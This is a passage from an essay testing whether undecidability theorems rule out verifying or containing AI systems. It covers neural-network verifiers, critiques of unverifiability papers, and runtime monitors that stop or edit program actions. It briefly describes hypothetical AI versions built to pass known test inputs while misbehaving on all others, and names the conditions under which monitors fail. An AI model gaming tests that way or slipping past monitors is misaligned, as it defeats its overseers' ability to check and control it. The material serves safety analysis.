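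This is useful protection against viruses, because most computers survive an occasional infection and their owners can restore files from a backup. It would be much less reassuring against a program that could do irreparable harm the first time a detector missed it. There we would want a sound verifier and would have to accept its false alarms.

### Are the hard cases rare?

If nearly all programs were easy to judge, a cautious verifier would seldom have to return "unknown". In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2013), Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved a result of this kind for Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. If the head tries to move left from the leftmost square, it falls off, and the computation ends without counting as a halt.

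The method runs a machine for as many steps as the machine has states. If the machine halts or its head falls off the tape within that time, the answer is known. Otherwise, the method gives no verdict. As the number of states grows, the share of machines that get a verdict approaches 100%.

A randomly chosen machine with a very large number of states will almost certainly enter a new state at each of its first thousand steps. Since its instructions for a new state are still random, the head is equally likely to go left or right, so it follows a random walk. The mathematician George Pólya showed that such a walk eventually returns to its starting point with probability 1, which here means that the head falls off the end of the tape. Nearly all machines therefore fail in this way before they compute anything of interest.

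The proof doesn't work for a tape without ends, because the head can't fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov found this dependence on the model unsatisfactory and asked whether the result holds for such tapes. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, still described the question as open. Hamkins and Miasnikov did show that, with either kind of tape, about 13.5% of machines are easy to decide: they never halt, because none of their instructions leads to the halting state. A machine with n states has 2n instructions, and each avoids the halting state with probability n/(n + 1), so the share is (n/(n + 1))^(2n), which approaches 1/e² as n grows.

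*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set "almost decidable" if its undecidability is confined to a negligible share of cases. Whether halting is almost decidable depends on how a language represents programs, and a language can be designed so that it is. Valmari imagines a language, SpaciousC++, in which a program of length n runs as ordinary C++ if its first n/2 characters are spaces and otherwise halts at once. Any C++ program still works with enough spaces added at the start, but nearly all possible programs halt immediately, so a tester that only counts leading spaces is almost always right.

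Bienvenu and colleagues rule out such tricks by requiring the language to be optimal. A language is optimal if no other language can produce any output with a program shorter by more than some fixed number of bits. SpaciousC++ isn't optimal, because it doubles the length of programs. For an optimal language, they show that there is a fixed positive share such that every algorithm gives the wrong answer or none on at least that share of programs at infinitely many lengths. Algorithms that toss coins do no better in this respect.

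The proof uses H, the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knew H could run all these programs at once, wait until H of them had stopped, and conclude that the rest never would. Bienvenu and colleagues show that H therefore can't be compressed to much less than n bits. But if an algorithm failed on only a tiny share of programs, the number of its "yes" answers would be close to H, and a short correction would give H exactly. That would compress H too much, so the share of failures can't be tiny.

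Valmari gives a different argument for languages in which every program has many equivalents. Suppose that, for each program, at least some fixed share of the programs of every large size halt on exactly the same inputs. Any tester T fails on the usual program that does the opposite of what T predicts. T also fails on all of that program's equivalents, so its failures never become negligible. Valmari couldn't establish whether C++ is such a language. Adding comments or unused text to a program gives many equivalents, but perhaps not enough.

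The answer can even depend on which version of the halting problem we ask about. Take a language in which the computer ignores everything after the end of a program, so people can append any text. Most long programs are then short programs with rubbish attached. A table of answers for short programs can tell us whether a program halts on an empty input in as large a share of cases as we want. But Valmari shows that when we ask whether a program halts given its own text, a fixed share of cases stays hard at infinitely many lengths, because the program can read the rubbish as input.

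We can't use these results to estimate how often a verifier will fail on real software, because nobody writes programs by picking characters at random. Virus writers look for the hard cases and Airbus avoids them, however rare or common those cases are. SV-COMP is better evidence about the programs people want to check.

### Agents that read each other's source code

Some writers on decision theory imagine agents that can read each other's programs and act accordingly. *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source* is a question on an internet forum whose writer objects that Rice's theorem makes this impossible. The writer argues that if no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program has a given property, one agent can't find out which decision theory another uses, and so can't reliably blackmail it. The writer adds that an agent can't even determine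 this about itself or an exact copy.

The replies argue, as CSER did, that the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about specific programs. The prisoner's dilemma shows what a cautious reader can achieve. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In this version, each agent receives the other's program text before choosing.

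A very simple agent cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and nobody can exploit it, but a single extra space in the other's program is enough to make it defect. A more flexible agent, known as FairBot, looks for a proof:

```
program FairBot(opponent):
    for every text t of at most k characters:
        if t proves that opponent(FairBot) = "cooperate" then
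            return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

FairBot always halts, because it tries only finitely many texts. If its rules of proof are sound, it never cooperates with an agent that defects against it. But it is incomplete, since it defects against a cooperative agent if the shortest proof of that agent's cooperation has more than k characters.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let S be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If S has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, so S is true. The theory in which FairBot looks for proofs can prove this conditional, "if S has a proof, then S". By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves such a conditional also proves S. Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of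 proofs, but FairBot does. The mathematician Andrew Critch proved a version in 2016 that covers this case. So an agent can establish something important about an exact copy of itself, which the forum argument claims is impossible.

The diagonal argument still shows that no agent can cooperate with exactly those opponents that cooperate with it. An agent called Contrary runs its opponent's program to see what it would do against Contrary, then does the opposite, so every opponent gets Contrary wrong. FairBot finds no proof that Contrary will cooperate, since any such proof would make FairBot cooperate and Contrary defect. FairBot therefore defects, and Contrary cooperates. FairBot has failed to cooperate with an agent that cooperated with it, but it has not been exploited.

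FairBot is impractical as written, because the number of candidate proofs it must try grows exponentially with k. An agent that wanted to be trusted could instead supply the proof itself, as in proof-carrying code, and the other agent would only have to check it. Both would also need assurance that the code they read is the program actually running. Unlike a virus writer, who gains from making code hard to read, an agent that hopes for cooperation has good reason to write its code so that a short proof exists.

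## Testing the inference: unbounded or finite machines

Premise 4 of the case against containment puts no limit on the system's time and memory, but every real computer, from a laptop to the largest data centre, has a fixed amount of memory. Critics of arguments from Rice's theorem often point this out and add, correctly, that every question about the behaviour of a finite machine is decidable. This is of limited practical help because the method that decides these questions takes far too long.

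### Halt or repeat

A closed machine receives no input while it runs. Suppose one has n bits of memory, counting everything that can affect what it does next: the processor's registers, main memory, disk and the program itself. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the machine has at most 2^n possible states, and its present state determines the next one.

If the machine has taken 2^n steps without halting, it has passed through 2^n + 1 states, counting the one it started in, so at least one state must have occurred twice. After the second occurrence, the machine does exactly what it did after the first, so it repeats the same loop forever.

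We can find out whether a machine with n bits of memory halts by running a copy of it for 2^n steps. The copy needs n bits and the step counter needs about n more, so a tester with slightly more than twice the machine's memory is enough. The same run shows whether the machine ever takes a forbidden step, because by the end it has either halted or started repeating itself.

Most computers receive input from a keyboard or a network. The tester then has to try every possible input in every state it reaches, but there are still at most 2^n states, and it can keep a list of the ones it has tried. If a program can rent extra storage as it runs, n has to include all the storage it could ever get.

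A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, which quickly becomes too many to check. A machine with 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 states. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80. A computer that had checked 10^18 states every second since the Big Bang would by now have checked every state of a 118-bit machine. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has roughly 40 billion digits.

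### Is there a shortcut?

We don't need 2^n steps to see that a program whose only instruction sends it back to its start will run for ever. We might hope for a method that is equally quick for every program.

The bounded halting problem is to decide whether a program p halts on an input x within t steps. It is decidable, since we can run p for t steps. But the number t is short to write down (a billion takes ten digits), so t steps can be an enormous amount of work for a short question. Suppose that someone has a faster tester B, which always answers correctly in fewer than t/2 steps when t is large. We could then write:

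```
program D(x):
    n = length of x
    if B(x, x, 2^n) = "yes" then
        loop for ever
    else
        stop
```

Suppose D runs on its own text, with enough comments added to make n large. If B returns "yes", D loops forever, so B is wrong. If B returns "no", D halts. B took fewer than half of the 2^n steps, and the rest of D's work takes far fewer than the other half, so D halts within 2^n steps and B is wrong again. A tester that is right about every program must therefore sometimes take about as long as running the program would.

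Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this kind of argument in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that programs given sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems. For example, programs can solve some problems in exponential time but not in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

This doesn't quite settle the case of the finite machine. The program D may run for 2^n steps and needs as much memory as B, so it may not fit into n bits. Deciding whether a given program halts on a machine with n bits of memory is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists, but nobody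 has proved it.

### A Rice-style theorem for circuits

A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into one output bit. It has no loops, so it always finishes, and we can decide any question about its behaviour by trying all 2^n inputs.

Some of these questions are easy. "Outputs 1 when all the input bits are 0" is a semantic, non-trivial property, and we can check it by running the circuit once. So a word-for-word version of Rice's theorem, with "hard" in place of "undecidable", would be false. In the late 1990s, Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan found a version that holds for counting properties, which depend only on how many combinations of input bits make the circuit output 1, such as "at least one", "exactly seven" or "an odd number".

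The proof combines circuits much as the proof of Rice's theorem combines programs. If a counting property is non-trivial, then for some number k it holds for exactly one of k and k + 1. Suppose we want to know whether a circuit C outputs 1 for no input or for exactly one, given that one of these is true. Build a new circuit with one extra input bit. When the extra bit is 0, the new circuit outputs whatever C outputs. When the extra bit is 1, it outputs 1 for exactly k inputs and 0 for the rest. The new circuit therefore outputs 1 for k inputs if C never outputs 1, and for k + 1 otherwise, so testing it for the property shows whether C ever outputs 1.

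This question about C can be hard. Given a number N, we can build a circuit that outputs 1 only when its input lists the prime factors of N in order and the smallest factor is below some limit. Since N has only one prime factorisation, the circuit outputs 1 for at most one input. A fast test for any non-trivial counting property would therefore let us factor large numbers quickly, which would break much of today's encryption.

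Computer scientists call these properties UP-hard. UP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has exactly one short proof of a given form. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* extends the result to problems in which a "yes" may have any fixed number of short proofs.

These theorems have weaker conclusions than Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm exists for the problems it covers but does not apply to machines with a fixed amount of memory. Algorithms do exist for bounded halting and for counting properties of circuits. Every algorithm for bounded halting is slow in some cases. The same is true for counting properties of circuits if UP contains problems with no fast solution, which nobody has proved.

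### Neural networks

In a feed-forward ReLU network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical verification problem is to determine whether any inputs within given ranges produce outputs that violate a given linear condition.

A network whose inputs are real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, but each neuron is either on (its sum is positive) or off. Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming quickly settles the question for that pattern. A network with N neurons has at most 2^N patterns, so the problem is decidable.

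It is also NP-complete, a result *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) credits to Guy Katz and colleagues. This means that a violation can be checked quickly once someone has found it, but a fast method for finding violations would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of finding values for true-or-false variables that make a logical formula true.

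A logical formula can be encoded as a neural network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each condition in the formula, such as "a or b or c", a neuron computes max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if at least one variable is 1 and 1 if all three are 0. For "not a", 1 − a replaces a. Inputs could lie between 0 and 1, so the network also computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes all these quantities 0, so a verifier that can rule out such an input can solve satisfiability.

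If P ≠ NP, an NP-complete verification problem is slow to solve in the worst case. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it, so NP-completeness alone doesn't prove that verification is slow.

Large language models are transformers, and several papers prove that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. But the proofs assume unlimited numerical precision or unlimited room for intermediate steps. Agarwal points out that deployed models have finite precision and fixed context windows (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. An AI agent that keeps notes in files has more memory than the model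 alone, but disk space is also finite.

### What neural-network verifiers can do

Researchers have held a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the latest one, which had 13 entrants and 3,373 problems in its main track. Some of the sets of problems were:

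| What the networks do | Parameters | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Encode logical formulas, much as above | 100 to 35,000 | 100 |
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 |
| Advise aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 186 |
| Classify images (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 |
| Classify images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 |
| Classify images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or about 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. The organisers recorded one of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

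The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each, so each has up to 2^300 patterns, as many as the 300-bit machine has states. The verifiers had only 116 seconds for each problem, but they don't check the patterns one by one, because a good bound on the outputs can cover a huge number of patterns at once. α,β-CROWN first computes bounds for the whole range of inputs, much as an abstract interpreter does. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it picks a neuron, treats the cases "on" and "off" separately, and computes tighter bounds for each.

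The 94% figure should be read with some caution. The entrants vote on which problems go into the main track, and nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Their input is a list of numbers that a much larger language model computes from the sentence, and nobody verifies the larger model. A deliberately simple verifier called SuperSimple, which looks for a violation and then tries a few standard bounds, solved 46% of the problems.

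Harder problems are easy to find. One team trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them robust, then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 60,000 problems about them and 1,000 seconds for each. The verifier ran out of time on 5% of the problems. For one type of classifier, widening the network raised that share from 6.6% to 14.3%.

The verdicts are also less certain than those of seL4's proof checker. The organisers can check a reported violation by running the network on it, but they have no comparable check when a tool reports that no violation exists. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to supply proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, users have to trust the verifier's code. An AI system wrote the code for the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Many verifiers also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the chip that runs the network rounds numbers.

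Current language models are far larger than any of these networks. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The gap is wider still for the image-classifying transformers in the table. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the team behind these transformers limited them to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

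The properties are also modest. A typical one is that a network will classify a particular photograph correctly even if every colour value changes by up to 1/255. This doesn't guarantee that the network will recognise the same object in another photograph.

### Verifiers that see only the answers

Agarwal claims that two independent barriers prevent anyone from certifying that an AI system is aligned over an open-ended range of inputs. The "semantic barrier" combines two earlier results. If P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks can run in polynomial time, because verifying them is NP-hard. Rice's theorem rules out such a verifier for Turing-complete systems.

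The "statistical barrier" is supposed to hold however much computing power the verifier has. A verifier can try only finitely many inputs in a limited time. For any finite set of inputs, there is an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same answers on all of them. The verifier must give both the same verdict, so it either passes a misaligned system or rejects an aligned one. Agarwal derives a trilemma from the two barriers: a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and fast, but not all three.

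Agarwal's running example is a system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tests only other inputs can't tell them apart.

But the paper defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and a verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05. Even a verifier that can't read θ can tell these two systems apart with a single test, at x = 0.05. Agarwal proves that n tests must miss a range of aligned systems at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, but does so by choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the verifier has chosen its tests.

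Nobody has proved that the statistical barrier holds for all verifiers that read a network's weights. If P = NP, there is a fast, sound and complete verifier for linear conditions on ReLU networks. A proof that no such verifier exists would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Agarwal nonetheless claims that the statistical barrier would hold even if P = NP.

The paper also reports an experiment in which Agarwal trained a ReLU network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A verifier that propagates intervals certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for regions of 64% or more. This is better evidence that intervals are imprecise, as they were for x − y, than for the trilemma, which Agarwal says it confirms. Each hidden neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines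 divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, so a verifier could check every piece exactly in a moment. The network was also only 95% accurate on a grid of test points, so it may fall below 0.5 somewhere, in which case withholding the certificate was correct.

The statistical argument does apply to verifiers that can only query a model and check its answers, which is how laboratories mostly assess language models today. Agarwal cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to produce disallowed content. OpenAI measured this on its own test set, so the figure doesn't limit how often the model might produce such content on other prompts. A thousand prompts drawn at random will almost certainly reveal misbehavior that occurs on 1% of prompts, but they will almost certainly miss misbehavior that occurs on one in a billion. Agarwal is right that anyone who makes a safety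 claim should state which inputs it covers and how often it might be wrong.

### All finite sizes at once

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues, as described earlier, that checking one finite system isn't enough, because a system that rewrites itself might turn into any other. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which in full is:

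> **Trakhtenbrot's theorem.** No algorithm decides, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures.

A finite structure is a finite collection of objects and the relations that hold between them, such as the people in a queue and who stands behind whom. A first-order sentence describes such a structure using "for every" and "there is", as in "there is a person with nobody behind them". The theorem holds as long as the language has at least one relation between pairs of objects.

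The proof constructs, for any machine M, a sentence describing a complete run of M: the tape holds the input at a first moment, each later moment follows from the one before by M's instructions, and M reaches its halting state at some moment. If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure in which the sentence is true. If M never halts, the sentence is false in every finite structure. The sentence's negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever, which no algorithm can decide and no search can confirm.

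Restricting ourselves to finite structures makes the problem harder. If we also allow infinite structures, the sentences that are true in all structures are exactly the provable ones, so a search through all proofs will find each of them.

But a verifier rarely has to cover all finite sizes. A company that sells a robot knows how much memory the robot has. Some programmers want a guarantee for every size, for example that a program sorts lists of any length or that a protocol works for any number of computers. They need to prove one particular statement, usually by showing that if the property holds for one size, it also holds for the next.

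Self-modification doesn't change this. On a closed machine with n bits, the program is part of the memory, so the 2^n states already include every version it could become, and the halt-or-repeat argument covers all of them. If the system can acquire more hardware, n has to include that hardware too. As long as there is some upper limit, the verifier has only finitely many sizes to check. The search would still take far too long, but not because of Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

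### What a certificate for today's version tells us

Gumbau Mezquita's result about self-modification, described earlier, is that for some rules no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will match the present one in having or lacking a property. He concludes from this that even if we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be.

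That doesn't follow, and his own example shows why. He takes the property "halts on every input" and a rule that replaces each program with one that halts on no input other than 0, so no successor has the property. If we know that the present version has it, we also know that the next version won't. The undecidability in this example comes entirely from not knowing whether the present version has the property.

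The worry is justified for other rules. Suppose the property is "returns 0 on input 7", and the next version does on input 7 whatever the present version does on input 8. Knowing that the present version returns 0 on input 7 doesn't tell us what it does on input 8, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. If the programs run on a finite machine, the question is decidable again, but deciding it takes the resources already described.

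He also considers verifiers that test each new version on a finite set of inputs and pass it if it does well on all of them. For any such verifier, he constructs a series of versions that behave well on the test inputs and badly on all others. Like Agarwal's statistical barrier, this result applies only to verifiers that don't read the program. It also assumes that whoever writes the versions knows the test inputs in advance. Since these versions misbehave on every other input, a few secret tests would expose them.

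Finally, he considers having one AI system supervise another, a third supervise the second, and so on. He argues that a supervisor can avoid blind spots only if it is at least as expressive as the system it supervises, so its own reliability is just as hard to certify, and adding more supervisors never solves the problem. This is a fair objection if the supervisor has to work out for itself whether an arbitrary program is safe, but it doesn't apply if the supervised system has to supply a proof, as in proof-carrying code.

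## Testing the inference: predicting a program or stopping it

According to premise 1 of the case against containment, containing a system requires determining before it runs whether it will do harm. This conflates predicting whether a program will ever do X with preventing it from doing X. The halting problem and Rice's theorem limit prediction, but prevention can be easy even where prediction is impossible.

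For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, but anyone can make any program halt within 1,000 steps:

```
program Limited(M, w):
    run M on w for up to 1,000 steps
    if M has not halted by then
        stop M
```

If M is the Goldbach program, nobody knows whether M would ever halt by itself, but Limited stops it anyway.

The time limit also cuts off a program that would have produced a useful answer at step 1,001, and we can't exempt all such programs without predicting which ones they are. Switching off the computer would prevent all forbidden behavior, so the interesting question is what we can prevent without disturbing programs that would have behaved well.

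Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, therefore require an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through complies with the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves any run that already complies. Alfonseca and colleagues ask for much the same when they define "containable", but their gate has to decide before the program starts. A runtime monitor can instead let HaltHarm simulate its Turing machine T and stop the program when the next instruction is "harm humans". If T never halts, the monitor never has to act, and nobody needs to know in advance whether T halts.

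### What a monitor can do by stopping a program

In the late 1990s, Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files work in this way. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), assumes that the monitor doesn't know what the program would do later, or what it would have done with other inputs. A policy that such a monitor can enforce must therefore meet three conditions:

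- The policy judges each run separately, because the monitor sees only one run.
- If a partial run breaks the policy, so does every continuation of it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a bad partial run through in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- Every violation shows after finitely many steps, because the monitor has to act at some particular step.

These conditions define a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens.

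> **Schneider's theorem.** If a monitor can only watch a program and stop it, every policy it can enforce is a safety property.

One safety property is "no sending after reading the secret file". To enforce it, a monitor needs only two states, and it starts in the state "not read":

| State | Program tries to read the secret file | Program tries to send a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
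| Not read | Allow, and change to "read" | Allow | Allow |
| Read | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

No program can send a message after reading the file while the monitor is running. When a program reads the file, the monitor changes to the state "read", and no rule leads out of that state. If the program later tries to send a message, the monitor is still in that state and stops the program before the message goes out.

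The proof covers any program, including those that nobody understands, those that nobody has written yet, and those with unlimited memory. The monitor needs to store only one bit. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it would break the policy if it ran unmonitored, but the monitor only has to detect an attempt to send.

The diagonal trick doesn't work against this monitor either. A program could contain a copy of the monitor and work out exactly how it will respond, but the monitor makes no prediction that the program could falsify. It responds when the program tries to send, so the program can avoid that response only by not trying to send.

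Monitors also combine better than programs do. Two monitors watching the same program enforce both of their policies, because stopping a program sooner never violates a safety property. A monitor can also keep a record of earlier steps. For example, it can add up an agent's bank transfers and limit the total as well as each transfer.

All this assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and can stop the program, and that the program can't alter the monitor. The word "send" in the table has to cover every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Somebody has to establish that these assumptions hold for each system. The seL4 team did this kind of work when it proved that its kernel keeps applications from modifying data without authorisation.

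### Making sure that something does happen

"Every request is eventually answered" is not a safety property. However long a request has waited, the program might still answer it at the next step, so the monitor can never be sure of a violation. If the monitor stops the program, the request will certainly go unanswered.

A property is a liveness property if every partial run can be continued in a way that satisfies it. For some liveness properties, a monitor can at least report success. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls a property co-safety if, whenever a run satisfies it, finitely many steps are enough to show that. "Delivers at least one parcel" is a co-safety property. "Every request is eventually answered" is not, because the program may always receive another request and leave it unanswered.

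A deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, such as "no request waits for more than 100 of the program's steps". A monitor can enforce this by stopping the program before the wait gets too long, but the person waiting still isn't served. Schneider gives an example from electronic commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service. It can't make the program deliver, and a program that stops complies with the policy.

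### Edit automata

A monitor can do more if it has other ways to intervene. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it didn't attempt. An edit automaton can hold back actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then perform them once the whole sequence complies.

Suppose a program may take money out of one account only if it pays the same amount into another. After the withdrawal, the run violates this policy, but the payment can still correct the violation, so the policy isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the program must either block every withdrawal or risk letting one through without the matching payment. An edit automaton can hold the withdrawal back until the program attempts the payment, then carry out both. Databases use the same idea for transactions.

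Ligatti and colleagues call a property a renewal property if an infinite run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Their main results concern properties that a program satisfies by doing nothing, and that an algorithm can check for any finite run:

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that, among these properties, a monitor that can only allow actions or stop the program can enforce exactly the safety properties, and an edit automaton can enforce all the renewal properties.

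Enforcement here is sound, and it is transparent in the strict sense that the monitor must output exactly the same sequence of actions when a run complies. Every safety property is a renewal property, but the rule about withdrawals is a renewal property and not a safety property, so edit automata can enforce more than safety properties. They can also enforce a few properties that are not renewal properties. If only one permitted continuation remains and the automaton can compute it, the automaton can carry it out itself.

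An automaton still cannot enforce "every request is eventually answered" if requests can overlap. Suppose request 2 arrives before the program answers request 1, request 3 arrives before it answers request 2, and so on forever. Every request gets an answer, but from the first request on, at least one is always waiting. An automaton that held everything back until no request was waiting would hold it back forever. Ligatti and colleagues make this point with a program that opens and closes resources.

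The automaton could instead insert a stock reply whenever a request has waited for 100 steps. Every request would then get a reply, but the automaton would also pre-empt a proper answer that was due at step 101. To insert replies only when the program would never answer, it would have to predict the program's behavior, which is undecidable in general.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

Enforcement can also happen before a program runs, by changing the program. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, compare three mechanisms:

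- A static check reads the program, always halts, and either accepts or rejects it before it runs.
- A monitor intervenes while the program runs.
- A rewriter takes any program and returns one that complies with the policy. If the original already complied, the new program must be equivalent to it.

By definition, a static check in this sense can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is decidable. Monitors can enforce more. Hamlen and colleagues prove that a policy meets Schneider's conditions, plus the condition that an algorithm can check any finite run, exactly when its violations are semi-decidable. "Never outputs F" is such a policy. A monitor can enforce it by catching F before the program outputs it, without having to confirm that the program complies.

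What a rewriter can enforce depends on which programs count as equivalent. Hamlen and colleagues show that, for some definitions of equivalence, the enforceable policies don't match any class in the arithmetic hierarchy, the standard ranking of undecidable problems by difficulty. Rewriters can enforce some policies that are too hard for any monitor, but fail on others that rank lower. These examples from the paper show the differences:

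| Policy | Static check | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the part of the disk that starts the computer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as it would if a certain file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The policy about the file is meant to hide the file's existence from untrusted programs. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. Checking this requires comparing two possible runs, and there is no limit on how long they might go before they differ, so a monitor can't enforce the policy. A rewriter can enforce it by changing the instruction that lists the files in a directory so that the list omits this one. This prevents any program from reacting to the file and doesn't affect programs that would have ignored it, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine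 which kind of program it is changing.

Even a rewriter cannot enforce the property "halts on at least one input" if equivalent programs must halt on the same inputs. Given any program M, let M′ take a number i and an input x, run M on x for i steps, halt if M has halted by then, and otherwise loop forever. The rewritten version of M′ must halt on some pair of i and x, and a search will find one. We then run M on this x for i steps. If M halts, it has the property. If it doesn't, M′ loops on this pair while its rewritten version halts, so the two are not equivalent. The rewriter may change M′ in this way only if M′ lacked the property, which means that M halts on no input. The rewriter would therefore let us decide whether any program halts on at least one input, which Rice's theorem rules out because this is a non-trivial semantic property.

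By the recursion theorem, every program that rewrites other programs leaves the function computed by at least one of them unchanged. A rewriter can still enforce a policy about outputs, because every program it produces complies with the policy, so any program whose function it leaves unchanged must already have complied.

### When control needs prediction

Hamlen and colleagues found that some policies meet the conditions earlier work had stated for monitors, even though no monitor can enforce them. In their example, a service lends a resource to a program and can't take it back. When the program announces that it has finished, the service may lend the resource to another program. The policy is that no program may use the resource after announcing that it has finished.

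A monitor could apply this policy at two different moments:

- It could block the announcement if the program might use the resource later. This would prevent the violation, but it requires a prediction that no algorithm can make for every program.
- It could raise the alarm when the program uses the resource after the announcement. This is easy to recognise, but another program may already be using the resource.

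Both tests classify the same programs as compliant, but the violation can be prevented only before it becomes recognisable. Hamlen and colleagues propose that monitors can actually enforce a policy only if it satisfies the earlier conditions and a rewriter can also enforce it.

To control a program without predicting its behaviour, a monitor must therefore be able to recognise a bad event from the present state, the record so far and the next step, and still be able to prevent the event at that point. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies the same conditions to safeguards for AI systems, which can suppress only events the system controls and act only on information they observe.

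*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes the requirement about prevention precise by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and those it can only observe. One policy forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can block the login. Another policy requires the system to deliver within three time units of a request. Both are safety properties, but a monitor can't enforce the deadline because a tick of the clock causes the violation. A policy is enforceable in the paper's sense only if every violation can be traced to a controllable action.

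Basin and colleagues also ask whether an algorithm can determine if a policy is enforceable. An algorithm can do this for policies that a finite automaton can describe, although the problem is PSPACE-complete. The problem is undecidable for policies written as context-free grammars, a richer notation that can describe nested brackets.

Stopping a program can also be harmful, as when a monitor switches off an autopilot in mid-air. A monitor that can only stop programs can't enforce a requirement that a program keep running. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) considers systems that can't be halted or delayed, where the enforcement mechanism has to correct a bad action immediately. This works only if an acceptable action is available at that moment.

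### Looking ahead

A monitor can sometimes recognise a danger sooner by simulating the program's next steps. Suppose that a program controls the launch of a satellite that has no radio receiver:

1. In steps 1 to 9, the program prepares the launch. The monitor can stop it at any time.
2. In step 10, the program launches the satellite. From then on, nobody can influence it.
3. In steps 11 to 109, the satellite's on-board computer runs its own program and nothing bad happens.
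4. In step 110, the on-board computer fires a thruster, and the satellite hits a space station.

The harm appears in step 110, but the monitor has to act before step 10. Suppose that it has a look-ahead of k steps, so that before allowing step n it simulates everything up to step n + k, including the on-board program and the satellite's orbit. It first sees the collision when n = 110 − k:

| Look-ahead k | Sees the collision before step | Can it still prevent the collision? |
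|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | No |
| 50 | 60 | No |
| 99 | 11 | No |
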